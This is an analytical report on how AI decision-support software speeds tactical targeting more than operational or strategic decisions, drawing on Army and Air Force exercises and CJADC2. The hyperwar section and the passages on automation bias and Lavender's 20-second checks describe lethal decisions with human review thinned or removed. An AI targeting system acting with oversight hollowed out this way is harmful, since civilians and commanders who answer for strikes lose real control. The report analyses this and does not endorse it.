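# How unevenly AI speeds up tactical, operational and strategic decisions in war

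## The three levels of war and the dispute over speed

Military planners divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers single battles and engagements, in which units find and attack particular targets. The operational level covers campaigns, in which commanders arrange battles, strikes and supply over days or months to reach a military goal. At the strategic level, governments and top commanders decide whether to fight, for what ends and within what limits. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at all three levels, mostly in decision support systems, software that gathers data, proposes options and passes on orders while a person formally decides. The best-known gains in speed are at the tactical level, where some targeting steps that took minutes now take seconds. Officers, scholars and the founders of companies that sell such software disagree about whether AI also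 speeds up operational and strategic decisions.

Officers in a battery of ground-launched missiles work at the tactical level. If the battery's job is to destroy enemy radars so that aircraft can fly in safely, they have to locate each radar when it switches on, pick a launcher and get permission to fire. The planners of the air campaign work at the operational level. They decide which part of the enemy's air defense to break first, how many days to spend on it, and where to put the battery and its spare missiles. The government makes the strategic decisions, such as whether to fight and whether to put the enemy's capital off limits.

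The division goes back to the nineteenth century, when industry made armies so large and wars so spread out that one general could no longer decide a war in a single battle. German, Russian and later Soviet theorists put a level of campaigns between strategy and tactics, and the US Army adopted it in its 1982 field manual. *Alien* (Kelly and Brennan, 2009) attacked this middle level, claiming in its subtitle that operational art had "devoured strategy". The strategic level is also defined inconsistently. William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, point out that American joint doctrine treats national policy, global strategy and theater strategy together, while Army doctrine separates the national from the theater level. A report of faster "strategic" decisions could therefore mean a president's choices or a regional headquarters'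 planning.

### The decision cycle

Most arguments about speed in war start from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The cycle, known as the OODA loop, dates from the 1970s. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) ranks it among the most cited and most debated ideas in modern military thought. For the missile battery, observing means picking up the radar's signal, and orienting means working out what kind of radar it is and whether it matters. Charles Krulak, then commandant of the US Marine Corps, made the usual case for speed in *Cultivating Intuitive Decisionmaking* (1999). He argued that the leader who gets through the cycle fastest disrupts the enemy's ability to respond. Decision compression means reducing the time the cycle takes.

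In a passage quoted in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022), Boyd expects cycles to take longer at higher levels of organization, because those levels try to control more things. The faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit inside the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole force loses its cohesion.

Rough time scales support Boyd. At the tactical level, an air-defense crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to act. In a Marine Corps training simulator that Krulak describes, a squad leader had to make 15 to 30 life-or-death decisions in 30 to 45 minutes, or roughly one every one to three minutes. At the operational level, the air tasking order, which assigns every aircraft mission, covers 24 hours. By a traditional estimate, an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and another 24 to carry it out. At the strategic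 level, a government may take weeks or months to decide whether to go to war, though a surprise attack can leave it only hours for its first response.

The British officer Jim Storr used the division's figures to argue against the loop itself. If a division went through the steps in order, one cycle would take at least 36 hours, but divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster. Other critics, Johnson reports, accept the loop for air-to-air combat but find little use for it in nuclear crises, civil wars or insurgencies. Boyd's defenders reply that the four-step circle is a simplification. In his full version, orientation is continuous. Culture, experience and new information keep reshaping it, and it guides the other three steps. This matters for AI because sensors and software speed up observation most directly, and seeing something sooner does not necessarily mean that a staff understands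 it sooner.

### What one faster step buys

Computer engineers have a rule, Amdahl's law, for what happens when part of a job gets faster and the rest does not. Suppose that a share p of the total time goes to steps that software can speed up, and that the software makes those steps s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of time the software does not shorten, and p/s is what remains of the share it does. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). The slowest step in the unshortened share is the pacing step.

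That ceiling can be low. Suppose that, for the missile battery, finding a radar and matching it to a launcher takes 20 minutes and getting approval to fire takes 40.

| Change | Find and match | Approve | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min | 1 |
| Matching 60 times faster | 20 s | 40 min | 40 min 20 s | about 1.5 |
| Approval twice as fast | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min | 1.5 |
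| Both | 20 s | 20 min | 20 min 20 s | about 3 |

Here p is one third and s is 60, so S is 1.49. An army that timed only the matching could truthfully report a sixtyfold speedup, but the crew's wait to fire would fall only from an hour to 40 minutes. Halving the approval time without any software, perhaps by letting a colonel sign instead of a general, would have saved slightly more time.

The same arithmetic applies at the operational level. If engagements like this one take up a tenth of a campaign's time, and the rest is spent moving units, repairing aircraft, assessing damage and planning the next phase, even instantaneous engagements would make the campaign only 1.11 times as fast.

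The formula has two weaknesses as a model of war. It assumes that steps happen one after another, but Storr's divisions show that staffs overlap them. It also treats the amount of work as fixed, but faster matching tends to create more work at the next step. If the software delivered a new target every 20 seconds, 120 would arrive during one 40-minute approval. The approver would then have to get help, let the queue grow or check each target less thoroughly. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox describe very light checks in Gaza, where the Israeli system Lavender estimated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. By their account, human analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each target the system passed on, often confirming only that the person was a man. An approval step can therefore become much shorter without being automated, because people check less.

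### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired Marine general who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, expect the time for the whole decision cycle to fall almost to nothing. They gave the old word "hyperwar" a new meaning, war so automated that people are almost absent from that cycle. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality* begins with the limits of human commanders, who decide slowly, can attend to only a few things at once and get tired. Because software does not tire and copies of it are cheap, Allen and Husain think an army could have a practically infinite supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making".

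They next argue that a small force can beat a large one if it is stronger at one place for long enough. Finding that place takes both campaign-level work, such as calculating how quickly the enemy can reinforce and resupply, and tactical work on targets and movement. Machines that did all of this together could gather a force, strike and scatter before the enemy reacted, with people giving only broad instructions.

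Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, expects this to reach every level because each phase of the loop contains smaller loops, so that war as a whole consists of a huge number of perception, decision and action tasks running in parallel. He imagines a battlefield divided into a grid. An AI calculates the balance of forces in each cell over a given time, then looks for the smallest movement of its own troops that would do the most damage. No human staff could follow thousands of changing cells. According to the summary of a December 2021 talk between Allen and Husain, *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), Allen concluded that a side that moves quickly forces its opponents to try to cut the time their own loop takes to zero, and they collapse under the strain.

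In the formula, hyperwar is the case where p is close to 1. If any important step stays at human speed, that step sets the pace and the loop does not collapse. Husain largely accepts this, since he makes the collapse depend on applying AI to every element of the loop. But his evidence comes mostly from single tasks with a clear score: a 2020 contest in which an AI beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, and systems that read chest X-rays better than radiologists. The grid is a better example of work above the tactical level. Husain calls the machine behind it strategic, but somebody else has chosen the machine's goal, which is to inflict the most loss while taking the least, and arranging forces to meet a given goal is operational work.

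Husain also made an exception for the decision to go to war. In an August 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, he predicted that the cycle would shrink "to nothingness" and that machines could take over much of the fighting, with commanders supplying intent, but he said the choice to start hostilities rests with humans. The hyperwar thesis is therefore strongest as a claim about how armies fight once a government has set its aims. How long the government takes to set those aims, or to change them during the war, is a separate question, and could become the longest delay in a war fought at machine speed.

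### Compression at the tactical edge

Other writers accept much of this for combat but don't expect it to extend to higher-level decisions. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* adopts Allen and Husain's definition but concludes that machines will make tactical decisions while humans continue to make strategic ones. On this view, automating tactical decisions would even give commanders more attention for larger problems. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues for machine speed in only one class of decisions, those where attack and defense run at very different speeds. It holds that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

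Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox expect machines to take the lead at the operational level as well as the tactical, and they think this may be appropriate. They compare this to chess, where a human partner adds nothing to the computer once a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. At the strategic level they want people and machines to work in pairs, because data alone cannot capture the moral side of the choice. They also expect those pairs to decide faster than today's staffs do. People who would keep humans involved in strategic decisions therefore disagree about who should run the campaign and whether strategic decisions will stay slow.

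Supporters of the tactical-edge view give two different reasons for it and do not always separate them. The first is that AI cannot do the work of the higher levels. Around 2021, the American Security Project thought that the human ability to solve varied problems and adapt to new surroundings might stay out of AI's reach for decades, but progress since then has made that assessment less credible. The second is that somebody has to answer for the decision, however good the software is. If higher-level decisions are slow mainly because of AI's limits, they should be speeding up now, but if accountability is the main reason, they will stay slow for as long as governments want them to.

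White (2026), also at the Army War College, sees different changes at the tactical and operational levels. At the tactical level, defensive systems such as the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx already predict where an incoming threat will be and fire at it automatically, a pattern he calls "predict-act". At the operational level, software increasingly produces courses of action, which are proposed plans that assign forces to tasks, each with a stated level of confidence. Commanders are moving from choosing a plan in the moment to authorizing in advance the conditions under which one goes ahead.

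On this account, a person still makes the decision, but earlier. Suppose that the missile battery's general spends two days writing rules under which the crew may fire on certain radars without asking. The crew then no longer waits 40 minutes for approval. Measured from the radar's signal, the response is much faster, but that measurement leaves out the two days. Armies call this kind of advance permission pre-delegation, and they practiced it long before AI. In a comment under White's article, Bill Ault raised a related doubt about the earlier steps. Ault wrote that a fused picture on a screen improves observation but may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up.

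### Merging levels

Another school doubts that the levels are separate enough for the question to make sense. Its argument is older than military AI. In December 1992 Douglas Macgregor, a US Army officer, argued in the Army War College's journal that new sensors and long-range weapons were wearing away the distinctions between the layers of command. His article, on future battle, was subtitled "The Merging Levels of War". *Future Warfare* (Torrens, 1995), a paper for the Naval War College, proposed a "direct link between strategy and tactics". Army doctrine at the time relied on the operational level to link the two.

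Krulak reached a similar conclusion by looking at the most junior leaders. In January 1999, according to a later Modern War Institute article, he told the story of a fictional Corporal Hernandez in what he called the "three block war". Marines in such a war might face every kind of tactical challenge within a few hours and three city blocks, with the media watching. A corporal's choice could then have operational and strategic consequences, so Krulak called such a leader the "strategic corporal". He wanted to train junior leaders to decide quickly and to support them when they made mistakes. Over the following decade, some senior officers drew the opposite lesson. They reasoned that if a corporal could lose the war, the corporal should not be making the decisions, and they took that authority themselves.

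That reaction shows how merging levels can slow a tactical decision. Once a small action may have large effects, a senior commander has a reason to want a say in it, and the request for permission has to go further up the chain of command. Levels can also merge in their consequences without merging in speed. Krulak's point was about consequences. A shot that takes a second can change the course of a war, but the government may still take much longer to respond. This combination of fast action below and slow response above may well be the most dangerous, since the damage is done before anyone with authority over the war has met to discuss it.

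Johnson applies this argument to AI most fully. He thinks confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects, because tactical decisions are never made in isolation. In his account, officers under pressure rely on the machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias, and this blurs the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgment. A false alarm can then start an escalation that no government chose. Junior leaders who are short of time may alter the software, or answer a cyberattack with some other kind of force, against the wishes of their political leaders. Generals who receive the same live data at headquarters are tempted to direct single engagements from far away. Johnson calls them "tactical generals" and worries that junior officers under them will never learn to decide alone.

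He presents his theoretical argument as a hypothesis to guide later empirical study, and he leaves open whether strategic corporals and tactical generals would reinforce each other or clash. The difference matters greatly for speed, because giving the corporal more authority removes an approval step, while a general who steps in adds one. His warning about consequences does not depend on the answer, and it complicates any proposal to give fast decisions to machines and keep slow ones for people.

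### What to ask of each case

Armies publish many figures for faster decisions, but most of them would fit any of these views until the reader knows what was timed. A figure may cover one step, such as matching a target to a weapon. It may cover sensor-to-shooter time, which runs from the collection of data on a target to the order for a weapon to engage it. Or it may cover a whole campaign plan, including the days that people spent beforehand on rules and permissions.

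An announcement usually describes the step that AI made faster, but the step that sets the pace of the whole decision is often in another headquarters or another country's capital. If that step took as long as before, the overall gain was small.

The last question is whether the slow step was slow for lack of computing or by choice. If the officer who approves the battery's strike spends most of the 40 minutes waiting for someone to count the houses near the radar, software can do the counting and remove that delay. But if the officer is waiting for a legal adviser's signature that the government requires, faster computing won't shorten the wait unless the government drops the rule. A few delays are physical, such as the time needed to reload launchers or fly aircraft. In practice the causes are mixed, and a commander who says the staff needs more time may mean any of them.

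## Army targeting exercises: Project Convergence and Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's best-known figure for faster targeting, a drop from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, comes from Project Convergence 2020, an experiment at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Army Futures Command, which develops the Army's future weapons and methods, wanted to connect satellites, drones, robots and guns through AI software. It showed the results to generals and reporters on September 21 and 23. Late that year, the XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-reaction force based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, began a separate series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps used them to develop Maven Smart System, the decision support system that US forces took into the 2026 war against Iran.

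### One engagement at Yuma

In the engagement that C4ISRNET described in most detail, satellites in low Earth orbit photographed mock-ups of enemy air-defense weapons and tanks on the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. There an AI program called Prometheus combined the sensor data and marked likely targets. The Army was still working on the program's accuracy, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found. The target then appeared on the soldiers' map display alongside the positions of friendly and enemy forces.

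Next, a program called FIRESTORM recommended the unit best placed to fire, based on the terrain, the distance, the weapons available and the number of other threats. It also kept two units from firing at the same target, which operators at the time had to settle by phone. For this target it recommended a long-range cannon. The operators accepted with a few clicks, and the gun fired at a point 40 kilometers away. Identifying the target and sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

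Software did nearly all of the observing and orienting in this sequence, and the commander only had to approve or reject a single proposal. Stars and Stripes reported that in a similar satellite-to-howitzer shot two days earlier, a human became involved only when a commander had to decide whether to strike.

### What the Army timed

Two weeks before, General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, had set the goal of cutting the time to see and hit a target to less than 20 seconds, including the howitzer shot, according to *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020). No howitzer could do that at 40 kilometers, because the shell would have to average 2,000 meters a second, roughly twice the speed at which it leaves the barrel.

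The figure that officials gave afterwards covered a shorter span. C4ISRNET reported it as sensor-to-shooter time, which stops at the order to fire, and added that it depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays between sensor and weapon. Suppose that the shell averages 500 meters a second and takes 80 seconds to reach the target. Without the software, 20 minutes of targeting and 80 seconds of flight add up to 1,280 seconds. With it, 20 seconds of targeting and the same flight take 100 seconds. Targeting is 60 times faster, but the enemy is hit only about 13 times sooner because the flight now takes most of the time. Halving the targeting time to ten seconds would cut the total by only a tenth.

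Reports of the event also differ on the numbers. Developers told Fox News that the process had taken "as much as 20 minutes" and now took "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". This compares the slowest old engagements with the fastest new ones, so comparing averages would probably show a smaller gain. The U.S. Army reported that the time needed to get information back to the soldier fell from almost 20 minutes to 32 seconds. A year later Lieutenant General James Richardson, the acting head of Army Futures Command, used another baseline at a think-tank panel, transcribed in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. He said that units at the National Training Center in California needed 14 minutes on average from seeing an enemy to putting rounds on the target, and that the 2021 exercise had cut this to "seconds", without saying how many.

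| Interval | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data collected to order to fire | 20 min | 20 s | C4ISRNET |
| Information back to the soldier | almost 20 min | 32 s | U.S. Army |
| Satellite sighting to cannon shot, one case | tens of minutes | under 1 min | Stars and Stripes |
| Sighting to rounds on target | 14 min on average | "seconds" | CSIS |

Even the pairs that show smaller gains suggest that the steps leading up to the order became more than ten times faster. The sixtyfold gain probably reflects what the system could do when everything worked.

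### A network for one event

Attempts to hit a target often failed. Roque watched the September 23 demonstration for the defense publisher Janes and judged in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second objective. But she also counted multiple misfires, after which people at the site began to ask whether the network was to blame. The Army's own news service reported that the demonstrations had not hit all their targets. A crew whose first attempt fails has to start again, and the published times do not include repeat attempts.

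The Army had built the network specially for Yuma. In *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020), Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the project, said his team had pushed the network to its limits and learned that "it is not going to be sufficient to scale". Coffman said that passing satellite data to guns looked simple but had taken weeks of hard coding. During the engagements, Army software engineers and scientists monitored the code that carried the targeting data. The 20-second figure excludes all the preparation, though an army arriving in a new theater would have to repeat some of it.

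The scenarios were small as well. The plan was for two sensors, two shooters and two targets at a time, as groundwork for using AI in brigades and smaller units. With so few targets, no backlog could build up for the person approving them. The targets were also mock-ups on a military range, so the commander had little reason to hesitate over civilians or over whether the object was an enemy weapon. Neither condition would hold in a war, so human approval would take longer.

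General Joseph Martin, then the Army's vice chief of staff, called FIRESTORM a prototype that was not mature enough to start a formal program. Stars and Stripes wrote that it could be a decade before soldiers at the training centers used anything like it.

### Later rounds, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 round included more than 110 technologies, up from about 30. It also brought in all the services and replaced the single sensor-to-shooter scenario with seven. In one scenario, which was closer to the operational level, headquarters commanded by two- and three-star generals had to share one map of friendly and enemy forces without relying on the usual central system. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the exercise, told the CSIS panel that the planners had expected this to be a warm-up. The staffs took three weeks to agree on a picture of the battlefield, in the same round in which gun crews got their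 orders in seconds. Some symbols flipped or changed color between services, so that a green box on a Navy screen turned red on an Army one, which completely changed its meaning. Faster target matching could not have helped, because the problem was data formats. Once engineers have solved it, the next staff should not have to wait three weeks.

Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) quotes Alex Miller, a science adviser to the Army's chief of staff, as saying that data now reached weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than in the first Project Convergence. Miller was presumably describing the transfer of data alone, not the 20 seconds of 2020, because a hundredth of that is a fifth of a second, too short for anybody to approve a shot.

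Miller also credited much of the gain to simpler procedures. The Army had stopped over-classifying information, so soldiers could send it to allies and other services without a person reviewing it on the way. It had also replaced slide presentations with a shared task board. These changes need very little AI. For comparison, Defense One noted that some Russian artillery crews in Ukraine, with reconnaissance drones and two years of practice but no advanced targeting network, could fire on a position within three minutes of spotting it. Cutting the time from 20 minutes to three achieves most of the possible saving, since a further cut to 20 seconds saves less than three more minutes.

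The next two rounds put even less emphasis on timing. Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025) reported that the main lessons of the March 2025 round were that the Army needed more robots and should combine its offensive and defensive fires. Preparations for 2026 centered on a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control. In an article that reads like promotion for the network software Lattice Mesh, ASDNews (2026) reported that the 4th Infantry Division had cut targeting "from hours to minutes" in a preparatory exercise, but gave no figures. The baseline is odd because in 2020 the Army had said the old process took about 20 minutes. Either the 2026 interval included more steps or the division had started from a slower process. In a separate trial in March 2026, success meant only that data got from an aircraft to an artillery unit,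 according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*.

The July 2026 round, Capstone 6, was the most realistic so far. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries trained at Fort Irwin in California against an American regiment free to act as it liked, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The opponents jammed signals, and heat that reached 50.5 degrees Celsius strained batteries. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, described the purpose as testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". This is a much larger claim than Murray's in 2020, but LaNeve gave no time figure, and the published accounts mostly concern whether equipment kept working and stayed connected. The Army was satisfied enough to expand the network. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*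 (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the corps, at Fort Hood, was receiving a basic version by September, although the Army had warned that some parts of the system might go no further.

### How the XVIII Airborne Corps built Maven Smart System

Scarlet Dragon began with less equipment and was much slower. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Bragg. The system passed the tank's location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the target. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024 the corps could do it in less than one minute.

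That is a speedup of more than 700 times, twelve times the speedup claimed at Yuma. But the 743 minutes came from a first attempt with unfamiliar tools, not the Army's normal pace, which officials at Yuma had put at about 20 minutes only weeks before. The two series started from very different baselines, and both got the pass down to under a minute.

The software came out of Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work started in 2017 and which at first used AI to search drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces how it became a targeting system. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine in charge of Maven, wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations. He found willing partners in the corps' commander, Michael Kurilla, and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan. Kurilla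 judged the project by how efficiently the corps found and struck targets, and did not hold the developers to a fixed list of features.

In each 90-day cycle, O'Callaghan set goals, companies wrote software, the corps tried it in an exercise, and engineers sitting beside the soldiers collected complaints for the next version. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse in changing weather, they had the developers improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped. At least 21 companies took part. Palantir, which started as one contractor among many, became the main supplier of the screens and workflow software.

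In the exercises, soldiers practiced the whole targeting sequence, from finding possible targets to firing at them, first in simulation and finally with live rounds. Based on Probasco's description, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Gathers satellite and other sensor data and highlights possible targets in images | Choose the algorithms and review the highlights |
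| Locate | Shows targets and friendly forces on a map | Check the position |
| Select and prioritize | Sends reviewed targets to the decision-makers | Decide which targets are lawful and which matter most |
| Get permission | Carries the request up the chain of command | Grant or refuse it |
| Assign and fire | Passes the approved target to a firing unit | Fire the weapon |
| Assess damage | Stores the assessments | Study the results |

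Image recognition helps mainly in the first row. In the later rows, much of the saving comes from ordinary workflow software that replaces phone calls and retyping. Probasco describes the older process as manual at nearly every stage, including seeking permission and matching munitions to targets. Fire support staffs also previously lacked easy access to satellite images, so some of the gain came just from giving them the data.

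### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco's most quoted finding is that the corps, using Maven Smart System, showed that it could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The 2003 cell dealt with targets that appeared at short notice, and many in the US military consider it the most efficient targeting cell in the country's history.

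The comparison covers only the number of people. If both cells handled the same targets in the same number of hours, each soldier in the newer cell did the work of a hundred in the older one, but a single target might still have taken just as long to get from the first image to the order. Fewer people probably means fewer handovers and so a faster process, but the staffing figures are not enough to confirm it.

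It is also hard to tell how the corps matched the two workloads. Probasco does not report the number of targets, the hours worked or the conditions for approving a strike in either case, explaining that operational details of a system still in use are not fit for publication. "Performance" could mean targets per hour, time per target or accuracy. Army Times described the finding as the "same workload", which is more specific than what Probasco wrote.

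The head counts may not cover the same jobs either. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, some of whom may have supported it from elsewhere. Company engineers worked next to the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, and the 20 may not include them. A wartime cell also has to run day and night for weeks against an enemy who hides and shoots back. The hundredfold ratio is therefore best read as the corps' own estimate of its productivity in an exercise. Even a much smaller true ratio would be a big change for an army, because a small headquarters is harder to find and easier to move.

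### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour. A decision here means choosing or dismissing a target. Army Times calls this an "ultimate goal", though press-release sites have since presented it as something the corps achieved.

At 1,000 decisions an hour, one commander deciding alone would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than a fifth of the 20 seconds that Israeli analysts reportedly spent on each target from Lavender. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check every target. These figures leave out time for breaks, handovers and discussion.

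The goal is more plausible than it sounds because some candidates can be dismissed quickly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obvious mistakes, such as a farm truck marked as a launcher, and one commander can reject each in a second. That leaves 2,700 seconds of the hour for the other 100, or 27 seconds each. Whether that is enough depends on how much checking was done before the target reached the screen. It may be plenty for a tank in open desert that analysts have already confirmed. For a building in a town, it is enough time to read a summary and agree with it, but hardly enough to find an error in it.

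The supply of weapons would also limit a corps that approved a hundred strikes an hour, because at that rate it would fire at 2,400 targets a day. Officers at the 2024 Project Convergence were already worried about wasting long-range missiles, after a think-tank analysis concluded that the United States would struggle to make enough of them for a long war.

### Before the sensor and after the shot

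The exercises show that software can cut the time between a sensor reading and an order to fire to about a minute or less, and that a small team can run the steps in between. Two Army organizations achieved this with different software, and reporters watched some of the shots at Yuma. The published times leave out most of what happens before the sensor reading and after the order to fire.

The times measured at Yuma began when a sensor collected its data, so they left out any wait for a sensor to get into position. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis of the 2021 round, told the CSIS panel that the Army had been optimizing the lower end of the process, from the satellite down to the gun, and "kind of forgetting" how hard it is to get a satellite into the right place. Units sometimes had to wait for the satellite to come around again. A satellite in low orbit takes about 90 minutes to circle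 the Earth, so with only a few overhead, the wait for a picture can be far longer than the time the software takes to process it. More satellites, drones and scouts on the ground would shorten this wait.

The published exercise results also leave out how long approval from higher up takes. At Yuma, one commander's consent was enough. Maven Smart System can send a request up the chain of command in moments, but a general or a legal adviser still has to read it. Even local approval depends on the network. Magsig told the panel that commanders need some kind of picture before they will trust a target enough to authorize a strike, and that on some days in 2021 position reports from vehicles and soldiers used 96 percent of the bandwidth.

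After firing, a force has to check whether it hit the target, a step called battle damage assessment. In 2021 the services had no common message format for these assessments, so one unit's system had no standard way to notify another's that a target was already destroyed. Magsig warned that an algorithm could then use up an army's ammunition by firing repeatedly at a destroyed target. His team proposed a format, and Maven Smart System gives analysts a place to store their assessments. But faster targeting means a force can waste more shots while it waits for an assessment.

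Resupply is slower still. After a Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2025, the corps' commander, Lieutenant General Greg Anderson, said its work was making the corps more lethal "at the tactical and operational levels of war". In the next exercise, in spring 2026, soldiers took on an operational task, planning how to sustain combat for more than 14 days. In Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026), Major Brandon Rose of the corps' operations and plans staff explained that supply reports start with the smallest units and can be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate by the time they reach the corps. The corps could pass a target to a battery in under a minute but not learn until the next day how many rounds the battery had left.

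Nobody wants that delay, unlike the delay caused by a legal review. The corps is looking at letting companies send reports from encrypted devices straight into systems such as Maven Smart System, and it hopes to build a dashboard that predicts shortages. The dashboard would speed up planning above the tactical level, as long as frontline units report accurately and the network keeps working under enemy jamming.

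## Joint command networks and the Air Force's DASH experiments

The Army's targeting experiments are part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a wider American plan to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service. Command and control means how commanders direct their forces, and the domains are air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. The Department of Defense set out the plan's goals in 2019. In 2023 it added data sharing with allies and renamed the plan Combined JADC2 (CJADC2).

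The department promised faster decisions at every level of war, but most of the published measurements cover tactical decisions. The best-documented ones come from DASH, a series of Air Force experiments that began in April 2025. Crews worked on planning problems with and without AI tools, and the Air Force reported on errors as well as speed.

### One network for every service

Each service had bought sensors, radios and software for its own use, and much of this equipment could not exchange data. *Defense Command and Control* (GAO, 2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the usual result as "swivel chair" analysis. Analysts in an operations center read data from several screens and type it by hand into another system.

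JADC2 would put the sensors of all the services on a single network, so a Navy destroyer could fire at a target that only an Air Force plane had detected. The Defense Department compares this to Uber, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Uber's software matches a passenger with a suitable driver nearby, and JADC2's would match a target with a suitable weapon, whichever service owned it. Unlike ordering a car, though, firing a weapon can require a general's permission.

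### Decision advantage

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) uses the phrase "decision advantage" throughout but never formally defines it. The nearest thing to a definition is the aim that the commander's decision cycle should run faster than the adversary's. Decision advantage is therefore relative. A force that takes a day to decide has the advantage over an enemy that takes two, but loses it if the enemy gets down to half a day. Decision times from exercises can't show on their own that an army has decision advantage, because they leave out the enemy's decision times.

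The strategy divides the decision cycle into "sense", "make sense" and "act", and counts the decision itself as part of acting. The department wants to speed up all three "at all levels and phases of war". C4ISRNet (2022) reported that when the department published the summary, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised dramatically faster information sharing and decision making. The strategy is meant mainly to help the joint force commander, who runs a campaign and so works mostly at the operational level.

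Much of the strategy concerns data standards, networks and security. A short passage on AI tools addresses the approvals that slow decisions down. According to this passage, the tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" from the strategic level to the tactical edge, which means delegating decisions in advance on a large scale. The strategy also relies on mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a goal and letting them act on it when they have no time or no working radio to ask for guidance. Neither measure requires AI, so the department evidently did not expect software alone to make the higher levels fast enough.

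### What the services had fielded by 2026

In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the department had a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) described it as an outgrowth of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. About every three months, a Pentagon office runs one of these tests, combining existing systems and live data to work on a particular problem.

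GAO reported two gains from them. Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This measures volume and does not show that any single target was processed faster. The other gain was in planning. Planners used to draft a course of action, collect supply information separately and combine the two in slides. After engineers connected the two data systems, planners could immediately see supply problems in a proposed plan and adjust it. GAO gives no times for this, but it is one of the few reported gains above the tactical level, and it came from connecting databases.

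Some officials expect much larger gains from AI than such results show. During a contingency operation, the targeting team of the XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day. Officials told GAO they believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, about 90 times as many.

GAO's main criticism was that the department had no way to measure progress across CJADC2 as a whole. The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". According to a senior Air Force official, people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Later briefing papers described CJADC2 as having no single end state and as not primarily about linking sensors to shooters. In October 2024 the team in charge listed 12 functions for its systems, including generating courses of action and managing rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. GAO called the list a clearer target but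 found no framework for tracking progress toward it. Officials at several regional and specialist commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The promise of faster decisions at all levels is hard to check because nobody has specified which decisions to time or what to compare them with.

GAO recommended a framework, a way to share lessons from experiments and a plan to address the main obstacles. The department agreed with the last two and partly with the first, saying a review process it was already introducing would serve the same purpose as the framework. In July 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

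Some of the obstacles come from rules more than from computing. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels caused some of the longest delays in sharing it, and the team running CJADC2 has no authority to change the classification rules. Working with allies adds further legal limits. Even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, those two cannot join the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

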